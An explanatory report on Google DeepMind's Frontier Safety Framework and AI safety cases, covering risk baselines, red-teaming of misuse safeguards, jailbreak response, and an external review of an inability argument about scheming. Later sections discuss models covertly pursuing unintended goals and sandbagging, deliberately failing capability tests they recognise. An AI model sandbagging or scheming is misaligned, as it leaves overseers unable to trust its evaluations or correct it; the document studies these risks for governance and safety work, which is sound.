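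The arithmetic also assumes that everyone Google blocks can find and use the rival's model, and that using both models is no better than using the stronger one. A reviewer should check both assumptions. If the two models have different strengths, the 100 attackers with access to both might succeed 4% of the time instead of 3%. The release would then add 1.5 attacks, three times the original estimate. The rival may also repair its safeguards or withdraw its model. The increase could then go back up to 2 without any change at Google, and the comparison behind the approval would no longer hold.

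#### Two different baselines

Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, rather than rival models, as the baseline for deciding whether a model has reached a misuse CCL. In the example, the unprotected model raises the number of successful attacks from 10 to 30. If those 20 extra attacks amount to additional expected harm at severe scale, the model has reached the CCL.

The threshold and the approval test have different baselines, so a rival's model can make a safety case easier to get approved but can't remove the need for one.

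A fixed threshold is useful because, if it moved with the market, the second company to build a dangerous model could skip the review by saying that its model added little to what was already available. With a fixed threshold, the company has to make that comparison in a safety case, where reviewers can challenge it. Version 2.0 was less consistent because it measured the CBRN level against a world without generative AI but the cyber uplift level against the AI tools of 2024, so help that attackers could already get from those tools didn't count toward the cyber level.

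#### For and against marginal risk

The argument for counting only marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it will change. If a stricter test led Google to withhold the model in the second column, that would prevent half an attack, because 25 of the 25.5 attacks would happen anyway. People who would have used the model for medicine, programming or defending computer networks would have to do without it or switch to the less well-protected rival.

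Google DeepMind also writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly across the industry.

The main objection is that risk can build up through a series of decisions that each look harmless. Suppose every developer will accept up to five extra successful attacks from a release, measured from the total at the time. If the total starts at 10 and each release adds five, it reaches 35 after five releases. Every developer has kept to its limit, but the total has more than tripled without anyone having to decide whether 35 was acceptable.

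A second problem arises once several dangerous models are public. Suppose two companies each offer an unprotected model that raises the success rate to 3%, and attackers can use either one equally well. There are 30 successful attacks. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers switch to the other and still succeed 30 times. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, yet withdrawing both would prevent 20 attacks.

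Marginal reasoning also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. In the earlier example, the rival's weak safeguards reduced the protection Google needed from 95% to 80%. If Google then relaxed its safeguards, the next developer could use that to justify relaxing its own.

The comparison is still relevant, because reviewers need to know whether a release would change anything. But a company could report both the increase in risk over the current situation and the increase over a world without generative AI, and explain any approval that depended on the first number. Google already needs something like the second number to decide whether the model has reached a CCL. Version 3.1 doesn't require the safety case to report both, and it doesn't limit the total risk from all available models.

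### What counts as acceptable

Google DeepMind doesn't publish the largest increase in likelihood that it would accept. In the example above, the reviewers could set the limit at 0.1 extra attacks or at 10 and still follow the test as written. The first version of the framework came closer, because its target for safeguards was meant to keep incidents below a preset limit, but it didn't give a figure for it.

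The framework also lacks a confidence level. The evidence must "suggest" that the increase is acceptable, which could mean anything from somewhat more likely than not to nearly certain. That difference can decide whether a model passes. Suppose 50 testers try to get past the safeguards in the example with no rival, and one succeeds. The best estimate is that 2% of attackers would get through, adding 0.4 successful attacks. But with so few testers, the true rate could be as high as about 9% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would add 1.8. If the limit is one extra attack, the model passes on the best estimate but fails on the cautious one. Both calculations assume that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

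The glossary doesn't define "acceptable" either. It says that residual risk should come within "the acceptable levels, as determined by the T/CCLs as relevant", where "T/CCLs" covers both kinds of threshold. One reading is that the CCL itself is the limit. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model below every threshold, so it might accept a more capable model once safeguards have made it no more dangerous than that. But the CCL depends on the word "severe", which the company also doesn't define. Frontier Risk similarly criticises the CBRN levels because version 3.1 doesn't explain how to tell "significant" harm from "severe" harm.

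This interpretation would also be hard to reconcile with the comparison between rivals. Google DeepMind measures the misuse CCLs against a world without generative AI, so a safeguarded model would have to add little harm relative to that world, however dangerous other models on the market were.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues write that a safety case should argue convincingly that the risk of harm is within "an acceptable bound". Someone has to specify that bound before anyone can check the argument against it. Without one, a reviewer can still find a missing attack route or a badly designed test. But two reviewers could agree on all the evidence, estimate the same increase in risk and still disagree about whether to release the model.

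Setting a bound for the whole industry would be harder than setting one for a single company. Suppose a government decided that, in the example, AI models together should lead to no more than four extra successful attacks a year, and four developers were each allowed one. This would prevent the gradual build-up described above, but someone would have to divide the allowance, and divide it again if a fifth developer appeared. No single company can do that through its own safety framework.

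### Proportionality and the immature science

Google DeepMind relies on proportionality rather than a numerical limit to decide whether a mitigation has reduced the risk enough. It calls proportionality "central" to this decision and says it should assess mitigations and their effects "holistically" and in proportion to the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

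Proportionality could mean that greater dangers call for stronger safeguards, which few people would object to. Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 supports this interpretation, since it describes the framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

The phrase about innovation also suggests that a safeguard's drawbacks can count against using it. Suppose an extra filter would reduce the expected number of additional attacks from 2 to 1, but would also block 5% of legitimate questions from security researchers. If the company may weigh the prevented attack against the blocked questions, it could leave the filter out and call the remaining risk acceptable. The framework has no rule for how many blocked questions are worth one prevented attack.

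Google DeepMind weighs costs in this way when it recommends security levels. For the cyber CCL, it says that higher security and the resulting "costs to innovation" are probably not warranted, because automated defences and social adaptation may limit the damage from a stolen model. For the CCL at which a model can automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security even though the costs may be substantial. Readers can see from these explanations which considerations decided each recommendation. The deployment test has no equivalent, and its list of factors doesn't include benefits. British industrial safety law also allows companies to consider cost, but it gives safety much more weight, as a later section explains.

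The company says it relies on judgement because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. This is a serious argument against a single numerical limit. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and if risk estimates vary by a factor of 100, a limit of one in a million gives a false impression of precision. A limit might also tempt staff to adjust their assumptions until the estimate fell just below it.

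Uncertainty is a weaker argument against stating any criteria. It is a reason to report a range and say which end reviewers should use. A developer could also set limits on things it can measure, such as the share of skilled testers who get past the safeguards or the number of hours they need. Google DeepMind says that its test results and "expert-driven estimates of other parameters" will let it detect changes large enough to invalidate a risk assessment. To notice such a change, staff must have some idea of how large the risk was and how much it could grow before they would withdraw their approval, and they could write down even rough figures for both.

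Zvi sees the same move towards holistic assessment across the leading AI companies. He thinks it can work where a company has a strong safety culture and respects the spirit of its rules, and that it fails completely where the people in charge only want to look safe. He considers the three major labs' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says "no one is willing to commit to anything".

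## What would such a safety case look like in practice?

The clearest picture comes from templates and worked examples of safety cases for advanced models, which researchers at universities, AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute have published since 2024. These are sketches of what a developer could argue, not the internal documents that Google's reviewers read.

### Four types of argument

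Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- Inability: the model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one if left unrestricted, but the measures around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
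- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts judge the model to be safe.

They define a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of, for example, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer has to show that the probability of one during a deployment is below a set limit (their example is 0.1%).

For example, a model might help someone attack a power grid. To make an inability argument, testers work out the steps of such an attack, build practice tasks that need the same skills, and show that the model fails the tasks even after extra training on worked solutions. If the model can do the tasks, the developer might instead make a control argument that filters and account checks keep attackers from getting its help. A trustworthiness argument would show that the model refuses to help, however an attacker phrases the request.

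Most safety cases would probably combine these types. A case about misuse, for example, is likely to need both trustworthiness and control, because refusals depend on how the model behaves, while a separate filter can block a dangerous answer the model has already written.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected that as models became more powerful, developers would rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference for systems too complex for people to assess. They rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. Trustworthiness is especially hard to establish because the developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in ordinary use, including on rare inputs that testers did not try. Clymer and colleagues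 thought this would probably require fundamental research advances.

Later papers apply these types of argument to particular dangers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyber attacks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) covers inability, control and trustworthiness arguments about models that manipulate people.

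Google DeepMind's procedure uses inability arguments mainly before the safety case stage. If testers conclude that a model is below every critical capability level (CCL), that conclusion is itself an inability argument, and the model doesn't need a safety case. Once a model has reached the cyber CCL, the company can no longer argue that the model is unable to help attackers, so the safety case has to rest on safeguards or on the model's behaviour. At the AI research CCLs, a safety case could still rely partly on inability, because a model might be very good at running experiments but poor at hiding sabotage.

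### Google DeepMind's outline for misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research approach to severe harm from advanced AI and describes two safety cases for misuse. The first is an inability argument, which uses tests for dangerous capabilities to argue that a model lacks them. The second is for models that have those capabilities and relies on red teaming to show that the safeguards are strong enough.

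Some of the safeguards they describe go beyond refusals and account checks. A developer could try to remove a dangerous capability from the model, but researchers haven't found a reliable way to do this, and it might damage legitimate uses too much. Monitoring can draw on the model's internal activity as well as its text. Developers can also use AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that an attacker who gets help from a model can do less damage.

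Staff first write a detailed argument for why the safeguards should be sufficient. They identify the assumptions the argument depends on, and a red team tries to show that those assumptions are false. The simplest argument is that if Google's own testers can't cause a harmless imitation of the damage, outsiders won't cause real damage. Shah and colleagues call this naive because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers.

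They therefore propose giving the red team advantages that an attacker wouldn't have. The testers might know exactly how the safeguards work, or staff might weaken the safeguards for the test. The red team should also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because someone who missed a weakness while designing a filter will probably miss it again while testing.

Red teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues write that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. For example, if skilled testers take 40 hours to get past the safeguards, reviewers still need to know how many attackers would spend that long and what they would do next.

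### A worked safety case for misuse

A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to take that step. The researchers come from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions.

They imagine a company that offers an AI assistant online. Tests have shown that without safeguards the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, so the company can't argue that the assistant is incapable of this. The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters both requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people to report jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to block the ones it has found.

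#### The claims

The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk from a certain class of harms above a threshold, *T*. The company could measure the risk as expected deaths a year or expected financial damage. The paper gives no figure for *T*, but the aim is to make the protected assistant about as safe as an unprotected one at some lower level of capability. This resembles one reading of Google's framework, in which the CCL itself marks the acceptable level of risk.

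Three claims support the top claim:

1. The assistant could push the risk above *T* only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its procedures, the assistant won't push the risk from that route above *T*.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for the whole deployment.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

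Most of the work is in supporting the claim about safeguards and procedures. The company has to show that its tests are more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it, that the estimate is below *T* for at least the next month, and that staff can correct a growing problem within that month.

#### Measuring the safeguards

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get the answers out of the protected assistant, for example by rewording a request, splitting it up or using a jailbreak they found online. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected assistant's answer). Each red-team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting round the safeguards.

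The company measures the delay from account bans separately, because actually banning the testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results less reliable. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get another account. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The company tries to make the testers more effective than a real novice. It hires them for their skill, pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice would need the answers in a particular order.

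#### From testing time to risk

The company uses what the paper calls an uplift model to estimate risk from these results. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the harm from a successful attempt (*D*) and how long people would persist before giving up. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, with no assistant and with an unprotected one.

Suppose a novice using the unprotected assistant makes *Q* useful requests a day. Making *r* requests then takes *r/Q* days. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E(r)* days, the novice needs that much longer to make the same progress:

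*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r/Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r/Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of success after the time in brackets. The company averages the protected chance over the different lengths of time people would persist, written as the distribution *f(t)*, and multiplies by the number of attempts and the harm from each success:

Risk = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>protected</sub>(*t*) *f(t)* d*t*

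It does the same calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result. The difference is the increase in risk from deployment, which is close to what the governance body has to judge under Google's framework.

The table applies the method to invented numbers. There are 100 attempts a year, and for each day of useful work with the protected assistant, the novice spends another day getting round the safeguards. After 60 days, the novice has therefore made only 30 days' progress.

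| Days before giving up | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 60 | 25 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 120 | 5 | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.45 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The protected assistant adds 0.55 successful attempts a year, compared with 4.95 for the unprotected one. If *T* were one extra success a year, the company could deploy the assistant with its safeguards but not without them. In this model, even safeguards that can be broken reduce the risk, because getting past them takes time and more people give up before they succeed.

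#### Reacting to a new jailbreak

A risk estimate made before release may not stay accurate, because many more people will look for jailbreaks afterwards. The example company keeps its red team working throughout the deployment and gives itself one month to respond if the estimated risk is on track to exceed *T*. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, so the one-month limit would have been enough. They stress that the month is arbitrary and that the method probably wouldn't work for harms an attacker could cause within days.

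#### Where a reviewer could attack the case

A reviewer could start by questioning the claim that only novices matter. Google's CCL for CBRN weapons also covers attackers with medium resources, and its cyber CCL covers attackers of any kind. The example would not cover a criminal group with a million dollars. The company would need either good evidence that the assistant adds little to what such a group can already do, or a second safety case for that group.

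The estimates of human behaviour are another weak point, because the red team can't measure that behaviour. In the table, only five people in 100 persist for 120 days. If 20 did, and only 55 gave up after 30 days, the increase would be 1.45 successes a year instead of 0.55. The assistant would then fail the test, even though the safeguards and the red-team results were the same.

The model also assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, but a capable assistant might lead people to try who otherwise never would have. If it raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, the expected number of successes would be 1.5, and the increase over having no assistant would almost double to 1.05.

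During the test, the company updates its safeguards every 24 hours, as it does in ordinary use, and also whenever a tester has had three requests fulfilled. The paper treats this as a cautious choice because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong and a novice could use 30, for example, that novice would face weaker safeguards than the testers did, and the test would underestimate the risk.

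Expert judgement also supports the choice of requests, the assumptions behind the uplift model and most of its numbers. If the company consults the same few experts each time, one mistaken belief could undermine several parts of the case. A reviewer could ask other experts to make their own estimates before seeing the company's.

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious. If the assumptions are too cautious, the company will keep raising false alarms and restrict useful products for no reason. The model is still useful to reviewers because they can change one assumption at a time and see which ones would reverse the decision, which they can't do with a written assurance that the safeguards are "robust".

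### An inability argument about scheming

Google DeepMind's framework cites a paper by the company's own staff as its reference for safety cases. In that paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming when Google used it internally. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Barrett and colleagues described the argument's structure in their external review of April 2026, but they couldn't tell whether Google had used the argument in a deployment decision or intended it only as research.

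The argument has two premises. The first is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both are true, the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

The researchers supported the premise about what scheming requires by comparing the model with a human employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They based the premise about Gemini's abilities on sixteen tests. Five tested stealth, meaning whether the model could act against instructions or influence decisions without anyone noticing. The other eleven tested situational awareness, meaning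 whether it could discover facts about its own setting and use them to complete a task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did so poorly on these tests that the researchers concluded it lacked the abilities needed for scheming. They extended this conclusion only to its immediate successors over the next four months. Google has since replaced it with more capable models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, so the result isn't evidence that Google's current models are incapable of scheming.

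Version 2.0 of the framework also allowed an argument based on automated monitoring, which Google DeepMind wanted developers to test with red-team exercises called control evaluations.

#### Does severe harm require stealth?

Barrett and colleagues dispute that it does. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it skilfully.

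Both examples were accidents, so they are limited evidence about scheming. The Knight Capital loss was also below $1 billion, the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike example weakens the comparison with employees. If an accidental change can cause billions of dollars in damage despite ordinary oversight, a deliberate one presumably can too, and it may not need to stay hidden for long.

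The system around the model may also make up for abilities the model lacks. The tests mostly examined the model alone, while an employee would use it with memory, software tools and access to internal documents. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running might find that information in its instructions. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the safety case to describe the whole system, including the people who oversee it.

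#### How much do the tests show?

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it must change a setting to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests in total. A model might also fail because it is bad at using software rather than because it lacks situational awareness. The reviewers think only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully support the claim that the model lacks stealth. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

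The Google DeepMind researchers had already acknowledged some of these weaknesses. They described certain pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that their comparisons with human performance were rough. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the tests moderately support the claim that the model can't reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

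The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which gives it a safety margin if the judgements about each ability are independent. If reviewers were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, they could then be 99% sure that it lacked at least one. But the judgements may not be independent. If a model deliberately did badly on every test, both results would be wrong for the same reason, and the second set of tests would add no protection.

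### Why inability arguments weaken as models improve

An inability argument fails once the model gains the missing ability. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what other people believe all make a model more useful, so Google would be working to add many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

The argument becomes less certain well before that point. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 50% of a set of tasks. If testers find that it solves 5%, they could have underestimated its score by a factor of five and the conclusion would still hold. If they find that it solves 40%, slightly better tools or a few more attempts might raise it above 50%.

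Developers also need the argument to hold until the next round of tests. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. To support this, they cite research that used smaller models to predict how models trained with ten times as much computing power would score on tests covering many subjects. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. An error that large hardly matters for a model far below a threshold, but it could cause developers to miss that a model scoring 40% is about to cross a threshold of 50%.

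Very large jumps seem rare. Shah and colleagues found only a few examples of a model going from guessing to over 90% on a task, and the two they describe followed increases of about ten times or more in training computation. However, their assumption is about progress for a given amount of computing power and research, not progress per month. If AI systems speed up research, the same progress could take much less time, and a safety case meant to last four months might expire after one month.

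*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* extends this concern to control arguments, which rely on a red team to find the best attacks a model could carry out. This becomes hard to justify when the model is as capable as the team's human experts, because it may think of an attack they missed. On this view, safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems will have to depend on trustworthiness.

### When models recognise tests

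A failed capability test is normally evidence that a model lacks the capability, unless the model recognised the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues note that Google's researchers acknowledged this possibility but didn't use any technique to rule it out. They also consider it circular to test for situational awareness this way, because a model with some awareness might be able to hide it.

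Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model might fail deliberately. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A model without it always fails the test, and a model with it passes 95% of the time if it tries. When the model fails, the reviewers can lower their estimate to about 1%. But if a model with the ability would recognise the test and deliberately fail half the time, the same result lowers their estimate only to about 12%.

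A model that recognises a test will sandbag only if it also has some tendency to do so. The reviewers object that the safety case gave no reason to rule out sandbagging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they don't present evidence that it deliberately failed. The problem is likely to be greater for newer models if they recognise tests more often, as Google has reported for Gemini 4 Argon.

Tests of safeguards can go wrong in the opposite way. A model that detects it is being red-teamed might refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, making the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues' misuse case depends partly on the claim that the model behaves the same way in both settings. In May 2025, they supported this claim partly by saying that models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to check that again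 for each new model.

Developers have some ways to reduce the problem. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues would have testers train the model on successful solutions before concluding that it can't do a task, because such training would make it harder for the model to keep failing. Barrett and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Developers can also rely more on safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation. An identity check works the same way whether or not the model has recognised a test, although it does nothing to stop a model already in use inside the company.

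## Who reviews the safety case and gives approval?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't identify that function. The closest public answer is in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a February account of how the company governs its AI work. The *Progress Report* describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". The passage doesn't mention safety cases, so the forum is the most likely reviewer, but this is unconfirmed.

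### How the description has changed

Under version 2.0, an "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate. Elsewhere in that document, Google DeepMind gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies for a different task, approving the response plan after a model crossed an alert threshold.

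Since version 3.0, the framework has called the "body" that gives approval a "function". A governance body is normally a group that meets, whereas companies also use "function" for a department or a single officer, as in "the compliance function". Google DeepMind still sends revisions of the framework to "corporate governance bodies", so version 3.1 contains both terms. Read literally, version 3.1 would require a committee to review changes to the framework but allow one executive to approve a release under it. The switch to "function" may be only a change of wording, though.

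Version 3.1 also added a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities as "clearly defined". The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating a problem, but it doesn't name any committee or give any officer's title.

Frontier Risk also points out that the document now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This leaves it unclear whether the laboratory or its parent company makes the final decision.

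### The bodies Google has described

Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* gives some details of two of the councils. The table combines these with the descriptions in version 2.0 and the progress report. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

| Body | People Google has identified | Described role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | None | Approves Google DeepMind's model releases |
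| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, who leads it | Works to protect against extreme risks from future AGI; under version 2.0, also reviewed how the company was implementing the framework |
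| Google Trust & Compliance Council | None | Under version 2.0, an example of a body that could approve response plans |
| AGI Futures Council | Members of Google's senior management and of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Makes recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI |

Only the Launch Review forum has explicit power to approve releases. The Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal review group, but Google DeepMind describes its work with research and product teams as "advising and partnering", which is different from being able to stop them. The AGI Futures Council includes the most senior people, but it makes recommendations on long-term questions, such as international standards and how to spread the benefits of AGI.

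Even if the forum reviews safety cases, it may not review all of them. Some internal deployments also need approval, but they aren't model releases in the ordinary sense, so they might never reach a forum for launches.

Google also reviews applications separately from the models they use, through expert risk reviews and several other launch forums. Suppose the Launch Review forum approves a model for programmers, based on a safety case that assumes the model can only answer questions. A product team later wants to put the model in a browser, where it can fill in forms and send messages. The browser's reviewers would need to know what the safety case assumed, and someone would have to decide whether the original reviewers needed to look at it again. Google hasn't explained in the framework or the progress report how the two kinds of review fit together.

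### How the reviewers reach a decision

Version 3.1 doesn't set a decision rule. The reviewers might vote, need to agree unanimously, or advise a single executive who decides.

The choice can matter as much as the quality of the reviewers. Suppose each of seven reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a safety case and objecting, and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound one. The table shows what happens if they judge independently, without discussing the case.

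| Decision rule | Chance of stopping the flawed case | Chance of stopping a sound case |
|---|---|---|
| One executive decides alone | 30% | 5% |
| A majority of the seven must object | 13% | Less than 0.1% |
| Any of the seven can block the release | 92% | 30% |

Giving every member a veto catches far more flawed cases, but it delays almost a third of the sound ones. Real reviewers would talk to each other, and someone who found a flaw might persuade the rest, so majority voting would probably do better than it does in the table. The veto would do worse if all seven members tended to miss the same flaws, for example because they relied on the same summary of the red-team results.

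#### Independence from product teams

Google DeepMind doesn't require the reviewers to be separate from the people who built the model or want to sell it. Shah and colleagues argue that a red team should be separate from the people who build the safeguards, and the same reasoning applies to reviewers. An executive whose results depend on launching a model by a certain date also has a reason to accept a weak safety case.

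Independence also has drawbacks, because reviewers who are far removed from the work may not know which questions to ask and depend on others for information. This tension came up when Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the move led to fears about the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. It isn't clear how much this team contributes to safety case reviews. If it does, the move would take it further from the laboratory's launch deadlines but also from the models.

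#### Disagreement among staff

The framework mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them, so it is unclear whether they ensure that reviewers hear about objections. Suppose a biosecurity specialist thinks the red team was too small, and her manager disagrees. One procedure might let her take her objection directly to the people making the decision. Another might let the manager take the dispute to a more senior executive, who could overrule her before the reviewers heard about it.

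A written record of objections would be useful even when the reviewers overrule them. If attackers later got past the safeguards in the way the specialist had predicted, the company would know which part of the safety case to re-examine first.

#### Refusals

The framework doesn't commit Google DeepMind to publishing how many safety cases its reviewers reject. Outsiders can't easily work out the number, because Google's model cards describe models it has released. If reviewers sent a safety case back twice and approved it the third time, the public would see only the approval.

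A restricted release is also hard to interpret. Google initially limited Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, and its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called for "a phased approach", according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The reviewers may have rejected a wider launch, or the product team may have proposed a limited one from the start.

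The number of refusals would be hard to interpret on its own, because a company with none might have reviewers who approve everything or staff who fix problems before submitting a safety case. Publishing how many cases reviewers returned for more work, and the usual reasons, would help distinguish the two.

### Should Google name the decision-makers?

Frontier Risk calls the new governance section "thin". Its author, a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, objects that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how it divides up decisions, how staff escalate problems, who can stop a release or how the company settles disputes between teams. The author still considers version 3.1 an improvement overall.

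A company has reasons to keep the arrangement flexible, although Google DeepMind gives none in the governance section. A private test with 40 known scientists may not need the same reviewers as a launch to hundreds of millions of people, and a biological risk calls for different expertise from a cyber risk. Companies also reorganise often, so a framework that named particular committees could soon be out of date. Naming individuals might expose them to threats or lobbying.

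These are good reasons not to publish a list of people, but weaker reasons not to publish the rule for who decides. Without identifying anyone, Google could state, for example, that a committee decides on public releases and an officer in a specified role decides on small tests. It could also state whether the head of safety can block a release.

The word "appropriate" is also a problem because it may let Google choose the reviewers for each case. Google could then, in principle, take a doubtful safety case to whichever group was most likely to accept it. There is no evidence that it has done this, but choosing reviewers by a rule fixed in advance would prevent it and protect Google from the suspicion.

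### Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have been more specific than Google about who decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to deploy the model. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since said it will seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions, as Frontier Risk notes.

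In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Google DeepMind's approval rule applies later, at deployment, and does not cover further training.

In both companies, then, executives make the decision and safety staff have no veto. Publishing the names of the roles lets outsiders know whom to hold responsible if a release goes wrong, which they can't learn from Google's framework, but it doesn't make the decision independent of management.

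### Outside experts

Google DeepMind may consult outside experts at several points, mostly to help it measure the risk. They can test how capable a model is and, "as needed", help analyse the danger after the model crosses an alert threshold. The company doesn't mention them in its description of the final review. Frontier Risk adds that the framework doesn't specify when Google would involve them or what information they would receive.

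In practice, Google does use external evaluators. According to its progress report, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on independent external safety testing.

Outside testers provide evidence, but someone inside Google still has to decide whether it is good enough. For example, an outside laboratory might find that getting past a model's safeguards took 30 hours. Google's reviewers would then decide whether 30 hours is long enough, and the laboratory may never learn what they decided. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies also still do much of the testing themselves.

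Outsiders can also review the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues, whose criticisms of the scheming safety case appear in the previous section, came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They wanted to find out how valuable an outside review could be and how to do one well. They argue that outside review gives decision-makers a basis for trust that doesn't depend on the developer's self-assessment.

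But their review came out 11 months after the safety case, and the researchers had meant the safety case's conclusion about successor models to hold for only four months. To influence an approval, outside reviewers would need to see the safety case before the release. They would probably also need the company to give them confidential evidence and time to examine it.

### Informing governments

Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities when a model at a critical capability level (CCL) creates an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public. This information could include evaluation results and plans for safeguards. The company would share it only if doing so helps make frontier AI safer and confidential information is protected.

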